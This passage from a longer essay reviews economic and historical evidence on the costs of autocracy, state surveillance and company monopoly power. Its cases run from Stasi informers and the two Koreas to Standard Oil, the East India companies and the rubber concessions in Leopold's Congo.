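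Sen did not think democracy solved ordinary hunger. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared India's normal death rate, 12 per thousand, with China's 7. With 781 million people in 1986, India had about 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's rate. Over eight years, that is about 31 million deaths, close to a middle estimate of the toll of the Great Leap famine. Indian newspapers and voters responded to sudden disasters but put up with constant malnutrition and poor medical care.

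### Are people poorer under autocracy?

Most rich countries are democracies, but that doesn't prove that democracy made them rich. Prosperity might help democracy survive, or a third factor such as good courts might encourage both. Dictatorships also often fall during a recession, so a simple before-and-after comparison could overstate democracy's effect by including a recovery that would have happened anyway.

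Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, tried to solve these problems with data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They compared countries that became democratic with others whose incomes had followed a similar path in the preceding years. In simplified form, their model is

log income = *b* × democracy + *r* × log income in earlier years + country and year effects

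The country effects remove lasting differences such as geography, and the year effects remove worldwide booms and slumps. Democracy raises income by *b* in the first year. Part of that gain carries over into each later year, so the gains accumulate to

long-run effect = *b* / (1 − *r*)

The main estimate of *b* is about 0.8 percent, and *r*, which combines four earlier years, is about 0.963. The long-run effect is therefore about 21 percent. A country that would have reached $10,000 per person as an autocracy would reach roughly $12,000 as a democracy. Spread over 25 years, that is an extra 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points of growth a year.

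The result is sensitive to *r*. If *r* were 0.95, the same first-year gain would produce a long-run effect of only 16 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues got similar answers from two other methods, one of which used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to predict when a country would become democratic. That method works only if those waves affect the country's income by making it more democratic and not, for instance, through trade. The wider literature is also mixed. *Does Democracy Cause Growth?* (Colagrossi, Rossignoli and Maggioni, 2020) combined about 2,000 estimates from 188 studies and found a positive but modest average effect.

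Autocrats may also exaggerate their growth. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martínez (2022) compared official figures with satellite images of lights at night, which governments can't easily fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a reported rate of 7 percent would really be about 5.2 percent. After twenty years at those rates, reported income would be almost four times its starting level, and actual income about 2.8 times.

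Lights are an imperfect measure because a new steelworks and a new software firm of equal value don't give off the same amount of light. Martínez checked many such differences, and none explained the gap. The gap was also larger where governments had more to gain from exaggerating. His figure is an average, so it can't show which governments lie. But if it is roughly right, studies that rely on official statistics understate the economic harm of autocracy.

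### Are they less healthy?

Some of the most careful evidence on health compares siblings. In *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, Kudamatsu (2012) used surveys of mothers in 28 African countries to compare babies born to the same mother before and after her country became democratic. This removes most differences between families, but not the effects of other changes in the 1990s. Infant mortality fell by 12 deaths per thousand births, about 12 percent of the average rate. There was no such fall where the old ruler held multiparty elections and won. Better public health services seem to explain the improvement more than higher incomes do.

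In *The Relationships Between Democratic Experience, Adult Health, and Cause-Specific Mortality in 170 Countries*, Bollyky and colleagues (2019) studied adult health from 1980 to 2016. Ten years after a transition to democracy, life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, was on average 3 percent higher than in countries without a transition. The link was clearest for causes of death such as heart disease and road injuries. A country's democratic experience explained about 22 percent of the changes in its death rate from cardiovascular disease. When Bollyky and colleagues removed free and fair elections from their measure of democracy, the link with chronic disease and injuries disappeared.

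Ross (2006), in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?*, found by contrast that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child mortality. Earlier studies had often dropped countries with missing data, many of which were autocracies with good health records. Ross used statistical estimates to fill the gaps in data on 168 countries from 1970 to 2000, and allowed for lasting differences between the countries. Democracies did spend more on health and education, but he argued that the money mostly benefited people with middle and high incomes.

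These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ross covered a period in which communist governments and military regimes could cut child deaths cheaply with vaccines, clean water and basic clinics. Kudamatsu studied African countries that often lacked such services, and counted a country as democratic only after voters had replaced the old ruler. Heart disease needs years of treatment from a working health system, and patients have few ways to demand one from a government they can't remove. Democracies therefore likely have a health advantage, but it probably depends on the disease and on whether voters can really change the government. These results don't support the idea that autocracy by itself produces a health disaster.

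### Why does the spread between autocracies matter?

Suppose that income in every democracy grows by 2 percent a year, while income in half of all autocracies grows by 6 percent and in the other half shrinks by 2 percent. Average growth is the same in both groups. After thirty years, income has risen by 81 percent in the democracies. It has grown to nearly six times its starting level in the growing autocracies and fallen by 45 percent in the shrinking ones. These numbers are invented, but growth does vary more among autocracies than among democracies. An extra $1,000 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so the gains in the growing autocracies may not make up for the harm in the shrinking ones.

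People under a dictator live with the results of his rule, which may differ from the average for autocracies, and they can't vote him out if those results are bad. If one small group controlled the whole world, there would be only one result for everyone, and nobody could move to a better-run country.

Some of the variation comes from the rulers themselves. Comparing growth before and after a change of leader usually reveals little about the leader's effect, because economic trouble often causes the change. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, and tested whether growth changed more than was normal for those countries.

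Economic growth changed by unusually large amounts after autocrats died, especially those without political parties or legislatures to restrain them. Jones and Olken found no clear effect of leaders' deaths in democracies. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth, which would raise income by about a third over twenty years. Mozambique's economy was shrinking before President Samora Machel died in a plane crash in 1986, and it grew under his successor.

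It doesn't follow that we can tell which autocrats were good for growth. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, borrowed a method that researchers use to judge schoolteachers. A teacher whose class does well for one year may just have had a good class, and a president may have taken office just before a rise in oil prices. Their method discounts a leader's record according to how much of it could be luck. A simple version is

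estimated contribution = growth above the country's norm × *V* / (*V* + *E*/*T*)

where *V* measures how much leaders really differ, *E* measures the random variation in growth from year to year, and *T* is the number of years in office. Take *V* = 1, *E* = 25 and *T* = 10. A leader whose country grew 4 points faster than its norm gets credit for only 1.1 of them. If growth is more erratic, with *E* = 49, the credit drops to 0.7. (These values are also invented.) Growth is more erratic in autocracies, so an impressive record there proves less about the person in charge.

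Easterly and Pennings found few leaders whose contribution could be reliably distinguished from zero, and some of the most celebrated were not among them. This is compatible with Jones and Olken's result, because a group of sudden deaths can show that autocrats matter without showing how much any particular one achieved.

Even so, some autocracies did extremely well. Singapore's income per person rose from roughly $430 in 1960, a year after Lee Kuan Yew became prime minister, to about $12,000 when he stepped down in 1990 (neither figure is adjusted for inflation). Infant mortality fell from about 35 per thousand births to below 10. South Korea and Taiwan industrialised under military or one-party rule, redistributed farmland and sent nearly all children to school. Life expectancy in South Korea rose from about 55 in 1960 to about 70 by the late 1980s. Measurement error can't explain gains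 of this size, and hundreds of millions of people in democracies would have been better off with the same growth.

Two of these governments had also killed on a large scale. Taiwan's rulers killed perhaps 18,000 to 28,000 people when they crushed an uprising in 1947. South Korea's government executed tens of thousands of suspected leftists in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and some estimates exceed 100,000. Those victims did not benefit from the growth that came later. Both economies also kept growing after the countries became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s. South Korean income per person has roughly quadrupled since 1987, so dictatorship was evidently not necessary for growth by then.

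We remember some autocracies because they succeeded, but others failed. Mobutu Sese Seko, for example, ruled Zaire for 32 years with few effective limits on his power and left its people poorer than he had found them. Someone choosing a form of government in 1960 could not have known whether autocracy would bring them a successful ruler or one like Mobutu.

### How different were the two Koreas?

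Korea is the nearest thing to an experiment on how much a regime can matter. In 1945 American and Soviet forces divided the country along a line that two American officers had picked from a map. People on both sides shared a language and culture and had lived under one government for centuries. The North started with most of the heavy industry and electric power, and its people had been slightly taller than southerners.

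Most estimates put incomes in North and South Korea close together until some time between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, after which the South pulled ahead. South Korea's central bank estimates that in 2024 income per person was about 1.7 million won in the North and 50 million in the South, a ratio of nearly 30 to 1. The true ratio is uncertain because North Korea publishes few statistics and the bank values much of the North's output at southern prices. Other estimates are closer to 20 to 1.

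The difference shows in people's heights. Daniel Schwekendiek found that male North Korean refugees were between 3 and 8 centimetres shorter than South Korean men. Among preschool children the gap was about 4 centimetres for boys and 3 for girls. Refugees come disproportionately from the poor northeast, so they may be shorter than other North Koreans.

Life expectancy was similar in North and South Korea as late as 1980. The United Nations now puts it at about 73 or 74 in the North and 84 in the South. This gap is large, but much smaller than the gap in income, and life expectancy in the North is well above that of many countries with similar incomes. The regime kept the population poor, but it also built clinics and vaccinated children.

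In the mid-1990s North Korea had one of the worst famines of the late twentieth century. It had lost cheap Soviet fuel and fertiliser, and floods ruined the harvest in 1995. Estimates of the death toll run from 240,000 to 3.5 million, in a population of about 22 million. The highest was extrapolated to the whole country from interviews with refugees from the hardest-hit region. Most demographers now put the toll between 240,000 and 1 million, or 1 to 5 percent of the population. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland argue in *Famine in North Korea* (2007) that the government could have prevented many of the deaths by buying food abroad. Instead it cut its commercial food imports when foreign aid arrived. South Korea's economy shrank by about 5 percent in 1998, but there was no famine.

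The two countries differed in more than their type of regime. The United States gave the South large amounts of aid and a market for its exports, while American bombing had destroyed most of the North's cities during the war. The North later faced sanctions and lost its main sponsor when the Soviet Union collapsed. A comparison of only two countries can't show how much each of these causes mattered, although the North's leaders chose some of the country's isolation.

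Most of the income gap between North and South Korea in 1990 had opened while both were dictatorships. The South was an autocracy for most of the period before 1987, when it democratised, and by 1990 its income per person was already about five times the North's. That gap was far larger than the 20 percent that Acemoglu and colleagues attribute to democracy.

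## What is lost besides lives and income?

Like Korea, Germany spent forty years divided between a dictatorship and a richer democracy. East Germany's government fed and housed its people, gave nearly everyone a job and ran a working health service. It also ordered soldiers to shoot people who crossed the border illegally and barred students from university if it suspected them of disloyalty, harms that barely show up in death rates or national income.

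Such losses are hard to measure because freedom and friendship have no market price, and nobody can count the books people were too afraid to write. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how much people trust strangers or whether they vote.

### How did informers affect trust?

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, relied on informers more than on arrests. In the 1980s it had about 142,000 informers, or 0.84 percent of the population, and 85,000 regular staff. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. The Stasi could then block someone's promotion or ruin their reputation with half-true stories.

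*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) tested whether people from places with more Stasi informers fared worse after the regime fell. Simply comparing those places with others could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people were rebellious or industry was important, and those conditions could themselves explain later differences.

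The Stasi's own organisation offered a way round this. The central government made nearly all policy in Berlin, but each Stasi district office chose its own surveillance strategy. Officials had drawn the district borders in 1952 in a rushed and unsystematic way. Two neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a border were therefore likely to be similar, except that one might belong to a district that recruited more informers. In simplified form, the model is

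outcome = *b* × informer density + an effect shared by both neighbours + other characteristics

The shared effect controls for whatever the two counties had in common. A county's informer density could still reflect something specific to that county, so Lichter and colleagues used only the part they could predict from the average density in the rest of its district. They took the outcomes from a survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990, and assigned people to the county where they had lived in 1989, even if they later moved.

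The table shows their estimates for a one-standard-deviation increase in informer density, which is a little over a third of the average density.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Years of education | 0.28 fewer |
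| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |

Neighbouring counties that later had different informer densities did not differ noticeably in turnout or unemployment before the war, which supports the design. But the comparison included only 14 districts, and if those with more informers were also run differently, the estimates would include the effects of that too. The results also depend heavily on comparing neighbours, since across East Germany as a whole, trust was slightly higher where there were more informers.

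The study is less clear about how surveillance reduced incomes. Lost trust may have led to worse jobs, since political interest was already lower just after reunification, while the income gap appeared by the mid-1990s. But when Lichter and colleagues controlled for trust and civic engagement, the estimated income loss shrank by only about a quarter.

The same study also estimated that incomes would have been about 17 percent higher without any Stasi informers, enough to close 44 percent of the wage gap with West Germany. This figure is much more speculative than the comparison between neighbours because it extrapolates beyond the data, in which every county had informers.

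The effects were smaller among people born in 1974 or later, who spent only part of their childhood under the regime. Lichter and colleagues expect electronic surveillance to do less damage to trust between friends, though people might still lose trust in institutions.

### Can the damage last for centuries?

The Spanish Inquisition, which enforced Catholic belief from 1478 to 1834, also relied on secret denunciations by people who knew the accused. In *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021) collected records of 67,521 trials. For each present-day municipality, they took the years with surviving records and calculated the share in which the Inquisition tried at least one resident. They chose this measure because the Inquisition worked mainly through fear. It held only about 380 trials a year across Spain, but announced many sentences at large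 public ceremonies.

Places in Spain that saw more persecution by the Inquisition are now poorer, less educated and more religious, and their people trust others less. Drelichman and colleagues estimated incomes from satellite images of lights at night. Taken at face value, their results imply that Spain's output would be 4.1 percent higher today if there had been no Inquisition. They also imply that the share of people with at least a secondary education, which averages 47.5 percent, would be 2.7 percentage points lower in a municipality that saw trials in half of all years than in one that saw none.

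No one has local figures for income or trust from before 1478, so the persecuted towns might already have been different. Drelichman and colleagues looked for signs of earlier wealth and found that the Inquisition was far more active in towns that had a hospital in the sixteenth century, so it probably did not single out poor places. When they allowed for hospitals, the link between persecution and lower income weakened by about a third but remained. About half of all municipalities have no recorded trials, and in some regions it is impossible to tell whether none took place or the files are missing. Drelichman and colleagues accept that they have not strictly proved cause and effect.

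If the Stasi's effects were already fading in the next generation, it is surprising to find the Inquisition's after almost two centuries. Perhaps 350 years of persecution changed local habits more deeply than 40 years of the Stasi did. The Spanish estimates may also include other old differences between towns, which the German study was better able to remove by comparing neighbours.

### Do people create more when they govern themselves?

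In medieval Europe, some cities won the right to govern themselves. These communes protected trade and free movement, allowed more open expression and attracted religious and political exiles. *Creativity over time and space* (Serafinelli and Tabellini, 2022) examines whether self-government also made a city more likely to produce notable artists, scientists, writers and entrepreneurs. It uses an online database, drawn largely from Wikipedia, of notable people born between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries.

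After a city became a commune, births of notable creative people rose by about a quarter relative to the average, and they rose further in the following century. They showed no sign of increasing beforehand. For a city of average size, the gain is about 0.7 notable births per century. Wages and population did not predict creativity nearly as well as commune status did. Florence produced much of its greatest art in hard economic times, while Genoa was rich and artistically obscure for centuries.

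A rising merchant class might have demanded both self-government and paintings. To reduce this problem, Serafinelli and Tabellini predicted each city's status from the share of other cities in its region that were communes, much as Acemoglu and colleagues used waves of democratisation. A regional wave of self-government might begin, for example, when a lord died and his heirs fought over the succession. This method gave a larger estimate, an increase of about 47 percent, but it has the same weakness as before, since the waves may have influenced creativity in other ways.

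Some of the gain may also have come from other cities' losses. Communes drew in creative people from elsewhere, and young people in the places they left lost the chance to learn from them. Serafinelli and Tabellini note that their estimate is therefore not a simple average effect of self-government. Fame is also an imperfect measure, because proud and literate cities may have been better at preserving their artists' names.

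Creativity also did not require self-government. State capitals had about as large an advantage as communes, and Vienna had many pioneering artists and scientists around 1900, when an emperor ruled it. A court could pay for excellent music and still censor plays.

Rulers can do more direct harm when they decide which theories are true. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected genetics and claimed that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. He promised to improve harvests quickly, and Stalin supported him. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told the Soviet agricultural academy that the party's Central Committee had approved his views. Stalin had edited the speech himself. Universities then stopped teaching genetics, and by a common estimate about 3,000 biologists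 lost their jobs.

The ban was still in force when James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953. Lysenko lost his power only after Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, fell in 1964. By then Mao's government had used some of Lysenko's planting ideas during the Great Leap Forward, and they helped ruin crops.

Soviet physics was luckier than biology. In 1949 officials cancelled a conference that was expected to attack relativity and quantum theory, apparently because the physicists building the atomic bomb needed both. A ruler may protect useful knowledge this way, but only if he recognises its value. Soviet biologists could eventually catch up because foreign scientists had continued the work. If one regime had controlled research everywhere, they would have had no foreign work to learn from.

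### How happy are people under dictatorship?

Surveys of life satisfaction might capture losses that income misses. In *Money Does Matter!* (2004), Paul Frijters, John Haisken-DeNew and Michael Shields followed East Germans from 1991 to 2001, using the same survey that Lichter and colleagues later used. Average life satisfaction rose, and the researchers attributed 35 to 40 percent of the rise to higher household incomes.

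In a second paper that year, the same three economists used a different method and attributed only about 12 percent of the improvement to income. They attributed most of it to better general circumstances, such as greater political freedom. But they did not measure freedom directly, and their method could not separate the effect of the right to vote from that of other changes in those years, such as cleaner air and working telephones.

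The starting year matters too, because satisfaction had fallen from roughly 6.6 out of 10 in June 1990 to about 6.0 a year later, as East German factories closed. Much of the later rise was therefore a recovery. Even the 1990 interviews don't measure how satisfied people were under the dictatorship, because they took place after the Berlin Wall had fallen and East Germans had voted in a free election.

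Some autocracies score high on life satisfaction today. Saudi Arabia, for example, has ranked above Japan in recent editions of the *World Happiness Report*. People in such autocracies may be satisfied with their lives, or some may be reluctant to complain to an interviewer.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called this reluctance preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social or political pressure. A shopkeeper who dislikes the ruling party may still put its poster in his window. His neighbours conclude that he supports the party, so they hide their own doubts as well. Widespread discontent can therefore stay hidden even from the people who share it. In a survey a year after the East German revolution, 76 percent of respondents said it had taken them completely by surprise.

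Researchers can detect some falsification with a list experiment. They give one group three harmless statements and a second group the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Each person says how many statements they agree with, but not which ones, so nobody has to reveal their own opinion of the government. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60 percent of people support the government.

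*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, 2024) found that more than 90 percent of people expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly. In list experiments, which hide individual answers, the figure was between 50 and 70 percent. Fear probably explains part of the gap, but the method can also underestimate support. When Timothy Frye and colleagues tested list experiments in Russia with statements that people had little reason to lie about, the estimates were still too low.

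Approval of a party is also different from satisfaction with life. Someone who lies about her opinion of the government may be telling the truth when she says she is happy with her family and work.

### Is it bad to be powerless but content?

Even honest answers about one's own welfare may be a poor guide to it. Amartya Sen describes a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 percent of widowers said their health was poor or indifferent. Only 2.5 percent of widows said the same, although widows in India were a notably deprived group. Sen argues that the widows had learned to expect very little.

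Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) illustrates them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People without political power might stop wanting it. Whether they have then lost anything depends on what makes a life go well.

On one view, only experiences matter. Jeremy Bentham, who judged governments by the pleasure and pain they cause, would object to a dictatorship that frightens people but not to powerlessness as such. Supporters of this view can point out that one vote among 50 million almost never changes the result, so losing it does a person very little harm. Millions of people in democracies choose not to vote and don't seem to suffer for it.

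Others think powerlessness is bad in itself. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because everything he enjoys depends on the master's goodwill. Niko Kolodny emphasizes equality in *The Pecking Order* (2023), which offers an answer to the point about voting. A citizen with one vote has almost no influence, but no one has higher standing than he does, whereas a dictator's subjects are all beneath the dictator.

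Pettit's example of the kind master doesn't show on its own that power matters in itself, because the master may change his mind, or die and leave his slaves to a cruel son. Anyone who cares only about experiences can object to slavery because of that risk. To test whether power matters apart from the risk, we have to imagine a master who is certain to stay kind, and people's intuitions about that case are weaker and more divided.

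Robert Nozick's experience machine is a cleaner test of whether people value more than their experiences. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, and argued that most would refuse to plug in because they want to really do things. But when Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine, roughly half chose to stay. People may therefore resist Nozick's machine partly because they prefer the life they already have.

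Adaptive preferences, in which people come to want only what they can get, are a problem whether we think only experiences matter or that power matters in itself. If only experiences matter, a ruler could make his subjects better off by teaching them to expect less, and successful propaganda would count as a benefit. If power matters in itself, philosophers have to tell contented people that they are missing something they don't want. That can be condescending, since some people have good reasons to avoid politics, and some, like a nun who takes a vow of obedience, choose to give up power over much of their lives.

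Elster answers by asking how someone came to have a preference. The nun could have lived differently and decided not to, while the fox changed his mind only because he couldn't reach the grapes. The Stasi study offers some evidence of the second process. East Germans from counties with more informers were less interested in politics even after 1990, when they were free to take part. Their indifference may have been sincere, but surveillance had helped produce it. If researchers had asked them whether they missed political power, their answers would have understated what the regime had taken from them.

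Suppose 8 billion people were healthy, well fed and content, but couldn't change any law or remove their ruler. If only experiences matter, they lose nothing while the comfort lasts, though they have no protection if it ends. If welfare means getting what one wants, whether they are worse off depends on whether they still want power, or would want it if they had known anything else. If having power is good in itself, they are worse off the whole time, even if their ruler never makes a mistake.

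The loss of political power might be small for each person. If it lowers everyone's welfare by 1 percent, the total loss over fifty years is equivalent to 4 billion good years of life (8 billion × 0.01 × 50). But if material abundance under the same ruler made people's lives 10 percent better, they would still be better off overall. Anyone who thinks they should refuse this trade must either give political power much more weight or deny that comfort can make up for losing it.

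## What happened when companies held monopoly power?

A company that is the only seller of lamp oil can overcharge people, but it can't tax them, imprison them or stop them from moving away. Some companies have had those powers, usually because a state granted them. While ordinary monopolies mostly cost people money, people under company rule have lost their land and freedom, and in the worst cases have died in very large numbers.

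### What does a monopoly cost its customers?

Suppose people will buy Q units of a product at a price of P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to make. Competition between firms drives the price down to 20, so people buy 80 units. The most eager buyer would have paid almost 100 and so gains nearly 80, and the gain falls to almost nothing for the last buyer. The total gain to all buyers, which economists call consumer surplus, is ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200.

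A monopolist can set the price. Its profit is

profit = (P − 20) × Q = (80 − Q) × Q

which is highest when it sells 40 units at a price of 60. It earns 1,600 that way, against 1,500 at a price of either 50 or 70.

| | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 60 |
| Units sold | 80 | 40 |
| Consumer surplus | 3,200 | 800 |
| Profit | 0 | 1,600 |
| Total gain | 3,200 | 2,400 |

Consumers lose 2,400. The firm gains 1,600 of this, and nobody gets the remaining 800, because nobody makes the 40 units that people valued at more than their cost. Economists call this 800 the deadweight loss.

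The transfer to the firm is twice as large as the deadweight loss here, but standard estimates of the cost of monopoly leave it out because the firm gains what its customers lose. The transfer may matter more for welfare than the deadweight loss if the customers are poorer than the owners. If the monopolist could charge each customer the most they would pay, it would sell all 80 units and keep the whole 3,200. There would be no deadweight loss, but consumers would gain nothing from the product.

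Even then, nobody would be worse off than if the product didn't exist, because people can refuse to buy it. This limits the harm a seller can do without force, though much less when the seller has the only food.

### How large are the losses across an economy?

Arnold Harberger made the classic estimate in *Monopoly and Resource Allocation* (1954). He looked for industries in American manufacturing that had earned unusually high profits in the 1920s, and calculated how much output their high prices had prevented. The loss came to about 0.1 percent of national income. It was so small partly because of the formula for a deadweight loss, which is roughly

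loss = ½ × *e* × *m*² × sales

where *m* is the part of the price that exceeds cost, as a share of the price, and *e* measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With *e* = 1, firms that charge 10 percent too much in this sense cause a loss of only 0.5 percent of their sales. If *m* doubles, the loss quadruples.

Markups may have grown a good deal since then. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that listed American companies charged on average 21 percent more than the cost of an extra unit in 1980 and 61 percent more in 2016. With *e* = 1, the formula gives a loss of about 1.5 percent of sales in 1980 and 7 percent in 2016, though it is only a rough guide for markups that large. A minority of firms with very high markups account for most of the rise. The rise itself is disputed, and it is much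 smaller if spending on marketing and management counts as part of the cost of production.

In *How Costly Are Markups?* (2023), Chris Edmond, Virgiliu Midrigan and Daniel Yi Xu estimated a welfare loss many times larger than Harberger's. They put it at several percent of consumption or more, depending on the average markup they assume. Harberger compared each industry with the average, so he would have found no loss if every industry had overcharged equally. In Edmond and colleagues' model, a markup that all firms charge acts like a tax on everything and discourages work and investment. This effect accounts for about three-quarters of the loss. Most of the rest arises because the firms with the highest markups produce too little relative to other firms. The economists also found that penalising large firms could reduce welfare further, because the largest firms tend to be the most productive.

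I trust the direction of the newer estimates more than their size, because both estimates depend on costs that nobody observes directly. All three studies describe a country with antitrust laws, courts and many competing firms, so they are little evidence of what a monopolist would do without those restraints.

### Did Standard Oil help or harm people?

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and about ten years later it controlled roughly 90 percent of American oil refining. Its main product was kerosene for lamps, which fell in price from about 26 cents a gallon in 1870 to about 8 cents in 1885. Crude oil and most other goods also became cheaper in those years, so Standard Oil wasn't responsible for the whole drop. But its big refineries did cut costs, and millions of households could afford more light after dark.

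Standard also used its size against competitors. Railways gave it secret discounts and sometimes paid it part of what they charged its rivals. In early 1872 it bought 22 of the other 26 refiners in Cleveland within a few weeks, and many of the owners sold because they expected to be ruined otherwise. Economists still disagree about whether it also sold below cost to drive rivals out. In *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958), John McGee reviewed the trial record and found little evidence that it had.

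Falling prices don't prove that the monopoly was harmless. Kerosene might have become even cheaper under competition, though this would have been hard to test at the time. By 1911, when the Supreme Court broke Standard into 34 companies, new oilfields had brought in rivals and Standard's share of refining had fallen to about 64 percent. People the company had harmed could testify against it, and its customers could buy from someone else or go back to candles.

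### What did the East India companies do?

The Dutch state chartered the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and gave it the power to sign treaties, build forts and wage war in Asia. It wanted a monopoly on nutmeg, and nearly all of the world's nutmeg grew on the Banda Islands in what is now eastern Indonesia. Island leaders had signed agreements to sell only to the company, but they needed rice and cloth from other traders and kept selling to English and Asian merchants who offered better terms.

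In 1621 the company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded with about 2,000 men. His soldiers executed 44 leaders, burned villages and cut off food to people who had fled into the hills. The islands may have had about 15,000 inhabitants before the invasion, and perhaps 1,000 remained afterwards. The others had died, escaped by boat or been enslaved. Estimates of the deaths range from about 2,500, mostly from hunger and disease on the largest island, to 10,000 or more. The company then divided the nutmeg groves into plots and leased them to Dutch planters, who brought in enslaved workers from elsewhere to replace the islanders.

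The English East India Company depended more on its subjects, because it taxed them. In 1765 it obtained the right to collect revenue in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, which had perhaps 30 million people. The rains failed in 1768 and 1769, and famine followed. The company's collectors kept their demands high after the harvest had shrunk, as Mao's officials would in 1959. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that they had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, despite the deaths. They did so partly by making survivors pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled. Some of the company's employees and agents also traded in grain for their own profit while people starved.

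Hastings thought at least a third of the population, or about 10 million people, had died. The historian Rajat Datta has put the toll at about 1.2 million. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so the true figure could lie anywhere in between. Drought would have caused hunger under any government, and Bengal's earlier rulers had also taxed peasants heavily. The company is harder to excuse for spending so little on relief while it continued to collect so much tax.

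Parliament could overrule the East India Company and began to supervise it in 1773, long before the British Crown took over its territories. The immediate reason was that the company had run out of money and needed a loan. This example suggests that a government able to intervene may still wait until its own interests are at stake.

### How did the rubber companies rule the Congo?

King Leopold II of Belgium owned the Congo Free State as a personal colony from 1885 to 1908. As a constitutional monarch he needed ministers and a parliament to govern Belgium, but he ruled the Congo without either. He promised the other European powers free trade and an end to slavery, then in 1891 and 1892 declared unoccupied land and its products to be state property. The invention of the pneumatic tyre had just made rubber valuable. His state had too few staff to collect it, so he gave private companies the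 exclusive right to do so across large areas.

In the north, the companies Abir and Anversoise held these concessions from 1892 to 1906, and Leopold was the majority owner of both. According to Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), agents counted the men in each village and demanded from each man a tax of about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. In one district, men spent around ten days out of fourteen in the forest looking for vines. The agents' pay rose with the amount of rubber they delivered.

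Armed sentries enforced the quotas. The companies mostly recruited them from other parts of the Congo so that they would be more willing to attack villagers. A man who fell short might be whipped or killed, or the sentries might hold his family hostage. The companies required soldiers to present a human hand for every bullet to prove that they had not wasted ammunition. The companies also imprisoned chiefs, 44 of them around a single post in July 1902, and replaced those who resisted. Villagers had difficulty leaving, because the companies tracked people with their village censuses and punished chiefs when migrants missed their quotas.

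The number of deaths is very uncertain, and there was no reliable census before the 1920s. Lowes and Montero cite an estimate of 10 million between 1880 and 1920, about half the population. Lower reconstructions of the population decline start at a little over 1 million. The high figure covers the whole country and includes years after Leopold had given it up. It also includes a fall in births as well as deaths from sleeping sickness and other diseases, which spread partly because hungry people were moving around and had little resistance. Nobody can say how many people the companies shot and how many starved because they had no time to farm.

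Lowes and Montero tested whether the effects of the concessions persist today. European officials had drawn the borders along the edges of river basins when they knew little about the interior, so villages on either side were probably alike beforehand. In simplified form, their model is

outcome = *b* × inside the concession + a gradual effect of distance from the border + age, sex and other controls

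If schooling changes gradually across the region but drops suddenly at the old border, *b* measures the drop. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people just inside the border had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, when the average was only five. They were also about 26 percent poorer, judging by household possessions, and women and children were shorter for their age.

Lowes and Montero ran the same test on the Congo's other major river basins and found smaller effects in most of them, which makes it less likely that the basins themselves explain the gaps. Migration is harder to rule out, since nobody recorded who fled during the rubber years. The comparison also leaves out harm common to both sides of the border. Villages outside the concessions still belonged to Leopold, so the results don't show how much better off the Congolese would have been without him.

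Chiefs may be one reason the damage lasted. The companies had turned them into enforcers, and village chiefs inside the old concessions are still 35 percentage points less likely to be elected than those outside. They also do less to maintain roads and schools. Yet people whose families came from inside the concessions were, if anything, more trusting than others and more willing to share income, though the result for trust is clear only in the larger of two samples. In East Germany, surveillance reduced trust. The effects may have differed because Stasi informers were colleagues and neighbours, while the Congolese faced armed outsiders and had to rely on each other.

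The companies had little reason to preserve either the vines or the workforce, because Congolese rubber vines were delicate and plantations in Asia were about to end the colony's near monopoly. By 1905 the vines were almost exhausted, and the companies left a year later, under growing criticism in Europe.

### Why did United Fruit build schools?

The American banana company United Fruit held about 9 percent of Costa Rica's land between 1899 and 1984. It was the only employer in that area and required its workers to live there. The area is richer than its surroundings today, the opposite of what the Congo's example would suggest.

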